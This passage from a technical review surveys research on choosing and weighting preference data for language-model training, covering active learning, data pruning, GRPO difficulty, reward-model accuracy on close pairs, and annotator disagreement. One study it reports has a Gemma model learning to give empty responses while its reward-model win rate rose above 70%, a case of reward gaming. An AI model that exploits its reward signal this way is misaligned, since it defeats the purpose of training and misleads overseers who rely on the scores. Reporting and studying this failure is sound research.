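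*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reduction in labels. Using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Google DeepMind team matched the performance of standard training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Standard training here meant collecting all the labels on the starting model's responses before updating the reward model or the language model. The new method updated both after every 64 comparisons and used uncertainty about the rewards to choose which responses to compare. It also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance common in continual training.

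The tenfold saving therefore reflects several changes combined. A fairer test of the choice of pairs would compare it with random selection that also uses continual updating. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the human choices and judged the final answers. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they are extrapolating well beyond the 200,000 prompts they trained on.

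### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined rule from Muldrew and colleagues on newer models. The study trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each model wrote new responses throughout training, and a reward model or a GPT-5 model labelled the selected pairs. The random and active runs used the same prompts, starting models, number of training steps and number of labels. Most results are averages of three runs with different random seeds.

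Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons with GPT-5 models as judges. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its SFT version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so the active run brought no improvement over the SFT version.

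Win rates alone can hide serious damage, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In one run, Gemma gradually learned to give empty responses while its win rate, as judged by the reward model, rose above 70%. Active selection sometimes prevented such failures. On harmlessness prompts with the same reward model, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but didn't change with active selection. However, when Llama was trained on general instructions with a weak reward model, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 points with random selection.

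Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and training, 181 seconds compared with 9. The extra time could be worthwhile if expert labels were expensive and active selection meant far fewer were needed, but in this case it didn't reduce the number needed.

Oh and colleagues think selecting pairs carefully gains little when the model is already strong, because pretraining has taught it most of what it needs and the labels only have to steer it towards one style of answering. The model also writes its own candidate responses, so even a random pair shows two things it might say, and a random sample covers its behaviour broadly with almost no effort. In ActiveUltraFeedback, by contrast, the candidates came from 30 models of very different ability, so a selection rule could gain a lot by finding a good response and a bad one.

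This explanation fits the evidence, including Lin and colleagues' expectation that rules perform more alike on larger models. But Oh and colleagues did not test it directly, because they did not vary the strength of pretraining or the source of the responses separately. They also tested only one active rule, the one that had already done worse than random on Llama 2. That rule may also have a weakness in its first step, which sums entropy over every token in a response and so tends to favour prompts with long answers, whether or not the model has much to learn from them. The results are good evidence against using this rule by default, but weaker evidence against active learning in general.

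### A few hundred expert labels

The most striking reduction in labels comes from advertising. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trains models to recognise ads that break its safety policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads it shows are clickbait, so a random sample contains very few useful examples.

In their process, a language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, using only a written description. The team groups similar ads within each label and finds where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one. From these overlaps, it sends experts ads that are very similar but have different labels. If there are too many, it prioritizes those that cover more of the range of ads. Some of the experts' labels train the next version of the model and the rest test it. The process repeats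 until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two people who each called a random 5% of ads clickbait would agree on 90.5% of all the ads. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and the other models on about 250 to 450 expert labels.

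| Task | Model size | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with selected expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved considerably with a tiny fraction of the labels, and the smaller one matched its baseline with far fewer labels. But the selection of ads was only one of the changes. Experts also replaced crowd workers, whose agreement with the experts was 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one, and the share of policy-breaking ads rose from about 5% to 40%. An experiment that gave the experts the same number of randomly chosen ads, with the same balance of labels, would show how much selecting ads near the boundary helped. Krause and Chang add that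 expert agreement has to exceed about 0.8 for the method to reliably beat crowdsourced data.

In the study, experts checked single ads against a policy, so its results apply only partly to preferences. The model may misclassify an ad near its decision boundary even though experts agree about it, and a label then corrects the mistake. The same can happen with some preference comparisons, such as when only one of two answers breaks a safety rule. If such pairs are rare, searching for them and having a few well-trained annotators label them could work much better than labelling pairs at random.

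For other preferences, a prediction near 50% may be correct, and a rule that selects uncertain pairs would keep sending annotators pairs like the sentence game and the pet-discipline question. Expert annotators might read both pairs more carefully, but they would have no agreed standard to apply. Their labels on the pet question would depend on which experts the company hired.

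## What do data pruning and easy-to-hard training show?

Researchers were comparing easy and hard examples long before they trained language models on preferences. In data pruning, they remove part of a labelled dataset before training, while in curriculum learning they keep all the data but start with the easy examples. Most of the early experiments involved classification, where each input has a label, such as a photo labelled "cat". Hard examples usually worked better when data were plentiful and the labels accurate, and easy examples when either was lacking. Labels on close preference pairs are often unreliable, so the case for using hard examples is weaker for preference data of that kind.

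### How much data there is

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues worked out mathematically which examples a very simple classifier should train on in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). The examples are random points in a high-dimensional space, and a flat boundary divides them into two classes. The classifier has to locate this boundary from labelled points. The closer a point is to the boundary, the harder it is to classify.

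Easy points are more useful when the dataset has few points per dimension, because they show roughly where the boundary lies. With many points per dimension, the rough position is soon clear, and only the hard points help to locate the boundary exactly. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a neural network on different amounts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories.

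Pruning also needs a good measure of difficulty. In the theory, a rough classifier trained beforehand ranks the points by difficulty. If its boundary is 10 degrees off, discarding more than 76% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit, and if it is 20 degrees off, the limit is 54%.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proved that the best selection can discard nearly all the data. With 4,000 correctly labeled examples in 40 dimensions and an accurate ranking, the best rule keeps only about 80 examples, twice the number of dimensions, all from a thin band near the boundary. By the paper's formulas, the classifier then gets about 0.2% of new points wrong, compared with 2.4% after training on everything.

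Some of this gain comes from the choice of loss. Dohmatob uses squared error, which penalises a classifier for being too confident about easy points even when it is right. In Sorscher and colleagues' version, which has no such penalty, doubling the data halves the errors without any pruning, a rate that Dohmatob's version reaches only with pruning.

When data are scarce, Dohmatob's best rule keeps the easiest 54% of examples, if the ranking is accurate. With 100 dimensions for every example, this raises accuracy only from about 52.5% to 52.9%.

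In language modelling, too, the best examples to keep depend on how much data one keeps. *PPL-Factory* (2026) tested this on Wikipedia text. When keeping 60–90% of the data, choosing the easiest examples could work best, largely because this removed the noisiest ones. For much smaller selections, choosing at random from the middle of the difficulty range could work better. The preference results are similar, since Gao and colleagues' method worked with half of the pairs but not with a tenth.

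### How accurate the labels are

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extended the theory to labellers who use a slightly wrong boundary. When data is plentiful and the difficulty ranking is accurate, keeping the hard examples is best if the labeller's boundary is right, and keeping the easy ones is best if it is wrong.

This is because a labeller whose boundary is 20 degrees off mislabels only 11% of random points, but nearly half of those right beside the true boundary and almost none far from it. A biased annotator has a similar effect on preference data. Someone with a slight liking for longer answers will still choose correctly on the South African question, but may choose by length when two answers are almost equally good.

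The team tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photos, using one model both to label the photos and to rank them by difficulty. Keeping the easy photos gave a better classifier when that model had trained on 160,000 photos, but keeping the hard ones was better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. The extra photos also made the labelling model more accurate, so this test doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of better labels.

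### Examples that a model finds ambiguous

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorted examples by how a model's predictions changed during training. After every pass through the data, they recorded the probability that RoBERTa-large, a language model adapted for classification, gave to each correct label. This probability stayed high for "easy-to-learn" examples, stayed low for "hard-to-learn" ones and fluctuated most for "ambiguous" ones. "Ambiguous" therefore refers to the model's predictions, not to disagreement between people.

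The researchers then trained new models on a third of WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. They tested the models on held-out WinoGrande puzzles and on WSC, a similar test written independently.

| Training data | WinoGrande accuracy | WSC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest probabilities | 69.4% | 83.9% |
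| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Swayamdipta and colleagues got their best result on the unfamiliar test by training on the most ambiguous third of the data, which worked slightly better than the full dataset. But when they kept only the most ambiguous 17%, the model never rose above chance. Replacing a tenth of that selection with easy examples was enough for training to succeed, although adding too many lowered the scores again. A similar lack of easy examples may explain why Qi and colleagues got such a poor reward model from the hardest 5% of SHP.

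Many hard-to-learn examples had bad labels. The researchers used the average probability the model gave each example's label to flag likely errors, then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged WinoGrande examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others.

They also looked at SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by several people. When the model gave an example's label a low probability, people often disagreed about that example. How much the probability fluctuated added little more information about human agreement. The success of training on "ambiguous" examples is therefore not evidence that training on split votes helps.

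### Learnable but not yet learned

High loss can mean that a model has something to learn from an example or that the label is wrong. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, separate the two with a second model, trained on held-out data:

Learnability = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

The score is high when the reference model predicts the label well and the model in training does not. The following table shows the score computed with the DPO loss, using invented implicit gaps.

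| Pair | Gap in the model being trained | Gap in the reference model | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut, not yet learned | 0 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Clear-cut, already learned | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Near-tie or contested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 0 | −3 | −2.36 |

This ranking matches the earlier theoretical result that the best pair to label is one that annotators are sure of but the model is not. Huang and colleagues' alignment potential works in much the same way, but uses a reward model in place of the reference model. If a score averages over divided annotators, both rules have the side effect of discarding contested pairs, because these look as useless as near-ties.

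Mindermann and colleagues repeatedly drew a large random batch and trained on the 10% of examples with the highest learnability. They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, after randomly changing 10% of the labels. Final accuracy was 60% with their method, 50% with random selection and 4% when they picked the examples with the highest loss.

Picking the examples with the lowest loss under the reference model reached 43%. This method is close to Gao and colleagues' rule, but it kept only the easiest tenth of each batch, which probably spent too much training on examples the model had already learned.

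In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, trained image classifiers on 300 million photos, keeping half of each batch. Choosing examples that were easy for a reference model sped up training, while choosing examples that were hard for the model in training barely beat random selection. Selecting by learnability cut the number of updates needed to match random selection by 46%, and a version for images with captions cut it by 51%. Small models could do the scoring, so total computation, including the scoring, fell by up to 25%.

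Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) did not find this benefit in *No Train No Gain*, where they pretrained BERT, an early language model, with a fixed amount of computing time. After 24 hours, the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, was 77.8% with learnability selection and 78.3% with ordinary training. Ordinary training did about as well even when they didn't count the time spent scoring the examples. They argue that some earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers measured the ordinary run partway through, before its learning rate (the size of its training steps) had fallen to its final value.

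### Whether order matters

An easy-to-hard curriculum is supposed to help a model learn basic patterns before exceptions. But Mindermann and colleagues point out that a plain curriculum can't skip easy examples the model has already learned.

There is little evidence that order alone matters in preference training. When Gao and colleagues held the set of easy pairs fixed, shuffling them made little difference. Pang and colleagues' MixDPO also moves from pairs with wide gaps to pairs with narrow ones, but it switches from DPO to imitation partway through, so its results don't show the effect of order alone. That effect is hard to isolate because training usually reduces the learning rate over time. The last pairs then change the model least, so putting hard pairs last also gives them less weight.

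Easy-to-hard schedules are common in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) classes two of them, GAIN-RL and PREPO, as data pruning, along with SPEED-RL, which concentrates on questions of moderate difficulty. If a method changes both the mix of questions and their order, an improvement in training doesn't by itself show that order matters.

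### When a group of answers teaches nothing

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes the value of a question depend directly on its difficulty. The model writes several answers to one question, and a checker scores each answer, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the usual version, set out by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, each answer then gets an advantage:

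Advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

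If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, independently each time, the chance that all eight scores agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% |

A question the model almost never solves is therefore as useless as one it almost always solves. Easy questions also get easier during training, so they stop helping, while a hard question can become more useful once the model starts to solve it occasionally.

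In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested this on GSM8K, which has 7,473 school mathematics problems for training, and Tracking Shuffled Objects, which asks where seven objects end up after a series of swaps. Before training, each model answered every GSM8K problem five times and every object problem ten times. The researchers then selected the tenth of the problems with the lowest success rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth near the median and a random tenth. They trained on each selection with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using groups of eight answers. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

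| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3, 4 billion | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3, 14 billion | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4, 14 billion | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3, 14 billion | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
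| Shuffled objects | Phi-4, 14 billion | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

The hardest tenth gave the largest gain every time. On GSM8K it beat the easiest tenth by up to 31 points, but the random tenth by only 1 to 5. Switching from random selection to the hardest questions would therefore help much less than the comparison with the easiest tenth suggests. The advantage over random selection was larger on the object task, at 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of that training set is only about 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues give the largest gain as 47% in their abstract, but the largest in their results is about 40 points.

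The size of the GSM8K gains also calls for some caution. A gain of 40 points means Llama started below 60%, which is low for this model on school mathematics. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give the final answer in the format the checker expects.

There is good evidence for the mixed-group explanation. When the smaller Qwen model trained on the hardest GSM8K problems, scores within the group differed in 34% of training steps, compared with only 4% for the easiest problems. Across models and selections, this percentage accounted for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy gains. In a separate test, Pikus and colleagues trained each model only on the problems it had solved less than a quarter of the time. Three models trained on 343 to 409 such problems did better on GSM8K than when trained on all 1,000 problems in the original set, although one did so by only a point.

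The evidence that these gains carry over to harder tests is much weaker. Pikus and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model eight attempts at each of 15 questions from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students. The original model solved five questions at least once. It solved five after training on the easiest or random GSM8K problems, four after training on the middle ones, and six after training on the hardest, a gain of only one question over the original model.

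### Why hard questions differ from close preferences

A GSM8K problem can be very hard for a model even when its answer is easy to check. But the label on a preference pair becomes nearly random as the two responses get closer in quality. The pruning theories that favour hard examples assume that labels are correct even right beside the decision boundary, where preference labels are least reliable.

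Wang and colleagues show how much GRPO depends on the answer key. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. Performance rose, then collapsed as the models became more confident in their mistakes. When the researchers excluded the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, training remained stable.

GRPO can also turn a near-tie into a large update. Suppose a reward model, instead of a checker, scores four answers at 5.00 and four at 5.02. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers were wrong and four were right. If the 0.02 difference is only an error in the reward model, the update is just as large, but its direction is arbitrary. Wibisono and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this concern, since easier pairs in preference data gave better results under GRPO too.

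Material beyond the model's ability causes a different problem in DPO than in GRPO. In GRPO, a question the model never solves produces no advantages, so it mostly wastes time. In DPO, a pair the model keeps ranking wrongly still gets a large weight, which may partly explain why the hardest pairs were harmful in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The mathematics result is most likely to carry over to pairs that are hard for the model but have a winner someone can verify, such as Gao and colleagues' example of adding two long numbers. For a difficult technical explanation, annotators may be unable to tell which answer is right, so a developer would need a judge they could trust on answers that people can't check. For the pet-discipline pair, even a very capable judge would have no answer key to check against.

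## What do reward models learn from close pairs and split votes?

Reward models are much less accurate on close pairs than on clear-cut ones, partly because the labels on close pairs are nearly random. They do better when a small difference, such as one factual error, makes one response plainly wrong. Split votes cause a separate problem, since a standard reward model often gives the two responses almost as large a score gap when people disagree about them as when people agree.

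### Accuracy by strength of preference

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta measured how preference strength affected reward model accuracy. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on held-out helpfulness pairs, and the safety model on held-out safety pairs.

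| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, both models do barely better than chance, but a perfect reward model might not do much better. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, a model that always picks it will match a random annotator's label only 55% of the time. Meta found that annotators also agreed with each other less on close pairs, so these figures reflect both the reward models' mistakes and disagreement among annotators.

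Close pairs were also common, since the safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5% is possible only if more than half of the test pairs fell into the two weakest categories. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model. This makes sense because picking the worse of two close responses loses little reward.

People can prefer one response to another even when both have the same rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses separately and then choose between them. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Some of the equally rated pairs in Pang and colleagues' experiment may therefore have contained a better response, although models rather than people supplied those ratings.

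### Small differences with a right answer

Some benchmarks use responses that look similar even though one is wrong. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect small errors in content when responses differ in superficial polish. Of nearly 40 reward models, even the best did little or no better than chance when style favoured the wrong response. Researchers still use the benchmark, which has 1,327 questions on chat, mathematics, code and safety, according to *RightDiff* (2026).

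Reward models did better on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), another test that includes subtle errors. The reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. For some of the factuality questions, the researchers told language models to include subtle mistakes in their answers. The reward model with the best overall score, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, got 84.6% of the factuality questions right. It scored 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Reward models can therefore detect many small differences when those differences settle which response is better.

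The benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. A model that gives red 4.0, green 3.5 and brown 1.0 passes, because green beats brown by 2.5 and red and green differ by only 0.5. If green's score were 1.5, the order would still be correct, but switching from green to red would raise the reward five times as much as switching from brown to green. Reinforcement learning would teach the language model to say "red" every time. The Skywork model scored 81.2% on these questions, and the best score was 90.6%.

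### Adding the strength of a preference to the loss

If annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, training can use that information. The Llama 2 reward models did this with a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

Loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

Suppose the current reward gap is 1. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and the pair's weight in the update is 0.27. A margin of 3 raises the loss to 2.13 and the weight to 0.88, so training keeps widening the gap. A close pair gets a small margin, so its two scores can stay near each other.

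Meta found that margins improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta dropped the margins for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale.

Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", which is like showing the model the strongest preferences three times. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench with this scaled loss, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the margin loss. The benefit did not clearly carry over to language models trained with DPO, where the three losses gave length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates between 40.4% and 41.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the plain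 Bradley–Terry loss beat the other loss functions tested, so the case for scaling the loss by preference strength is modest.

Margins also require a number for each label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the margins equally by default, but annotators may not use the scale that way. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) avoid this assumption by requiring only that stronger preferences get larger reward gaps. They tried three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, averaging over 30 runs. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not help.

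When trained on how much annotators agreed, the reward model matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needed several annotators. This method treats a split vote as a weak preference, which is right for the sentence game but wrong for pet discipline, where all ten annotators had strong preferences.

### Letting annotators call a tie

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a third outcome, and *TODO* (2024) uses three-way labels to train language models directly. A common formula, which dates back to Rao and Kupper in 1967, adds a threshold t to the reward gap g:

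P(A wins) = σ(g − t), P(B wins) = σ(−g − t), P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

When t is 1, the chance of a tie is 46% at a score gap of 0 and 10% at a gap of 3. Training on a tie label therefore pulls the two scores together, while training on a forced choice between equally good responses pushes them apart in an arbitrary direction.

Allowing ties also lets annotators avoid judging small differences. Wang and colleagues left out the option of calling two responses equally good so that annotators would look harder for these differences. They found consistent preferences between equally rated responses, which suggests that this sometimes works. But for 22% of the pairs, the combined preference still rounded to zero, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training.

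### Removing the pairs with small gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *ActiveDPO*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and used it to measure the reward gap in every pair. They then removed the close pairs, trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps, and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

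| Starting model | Win rate: all pairs | Win rate: random pairs | Win rate: largest gaps | Share kept for largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The random and largest-gap columns show the best result among several subset sizes, so both are somewhat inflated. Filtering still beat training on the full dataset by 5 to 11 points. With DPO, filtering raised Llama 2's win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. Removing too many pairs made the results worse again, perhaps because the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference.

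Many of the small-gap labels seem to have been unreliable. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the dataset's label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the smallest gaps first had an accuracy below 50%.

However, the filtered reward models predicted held-out labels only about as accurately as those trained on random subsets, though they predicted larger reward gaps. In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength β. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger gaps, and a developer could get the same effect by lowering β. Comparing the reward models at several values of β would separate this effect from any other benefit of filtering.

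The theoretical argument for filtering is weaker than the experimental evidence. A dataset records the winning label as certain, even if only a share p of annotators would choose it. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting error in the pair's loss is (1 − p) × gap. They then average the two factors separately, as if they were unrelated, and conclude that larger gaps reduce the error. But p depends on the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the error is 0.09 at a gap of 0.2, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.14 at a gap of 3, so the near-tie has the smallest error of the three.

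### Why annotators disagree

A filter based on average gaps also removes evenly contested pairs, and to judge what this loses, we need to know why people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues listed the causes of split votes by examining 100 random disagreements from each dataset by hand. Three of them then labelled the causes of 50 more from each. One disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

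| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
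| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The three researchers' labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6, so these percentages are rough. Even so, errors clearly explain only a minority of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of them.

Most of these disagreements aren't about values either. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53. Annotators can firmly disagree about which is better without disagreeing on any moral question, so the pair is contested but has no value gap. Value differences are most likely among the refusals, which include the pet-discipline prompt. Safety accounts for none of the HelpSteer2 disagreements, probably because, as Wang and colleagues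 explain, its creators excluded unsafe content. The share of disagreements that concern values therefore depends heavily on which prompts a developer collects.

Standard reward models hardly distinguish split votes from agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. On held-out pairs, the model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when they split. The average rose to 1.34 for split pairs in which each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

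The researchers also tested whether small reward gaps could identify firmly contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label didn't solve the problem, with scores of 0.44 and 0.49. This is probably because a reward model has to score new pairs by general features such as length, and people can disagree about those features in one context and agree in another.

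### One score for two camps

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and the other 40% firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, to predict a 60% chance of A winning. It would learn the same gap if every annotator leaned slightly towards A and picked it 60% of the time.

Training the language model can then turn this mild preference into an almost absolute one. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), so if A and B are the only options and start out equally likely, the odds in favour of A become 1.5^(1/β).

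| β | Chance that the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |

The model reproduces the split among annotators only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it gives A to nearly everyone, including the 40% who firmly prefer B. DPO has the same ideal solution, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent this.

### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers the case of more than two responses. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

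A third response, C, is a badly written version of B. The larger camp ranks the responses A, B, C, and the smaller camp ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to both alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. The winner depends on which other responses the annotators see, and here adding a poor copy of B changed it.

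Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule may also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger camp pretends to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so A wins.

Borda count also ignores much of the difference between strong and weak preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of them from high-income families. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, is a small nuisance worth −1 to 80% of the students and is worth 10 to the other 20%. Showing it is worth 1.2 per student on average, but only 20% of the votes favour it. A model trained on numerical ratings could learn the average benefit, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone.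 The danger of counting strength is that people with extreme preferences get the most influence.

A single score works well when hidden context acts as ordinary noise. If people's departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same reasonable distribution for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others.

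The Borda theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all responses are compared equally often, and that the reward model can learn any scores. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the model generating those responses changes as new labels arrive. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting the exact ranking.

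### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the simplest version, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

A divisive response should get a large standard deviation. This spread represents differences between contexts, so more data won't necessarily shrink it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of this family of models.

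The researchers tested the idea on the Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction each annotator had followed. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in the model's reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed the hidden conflict.

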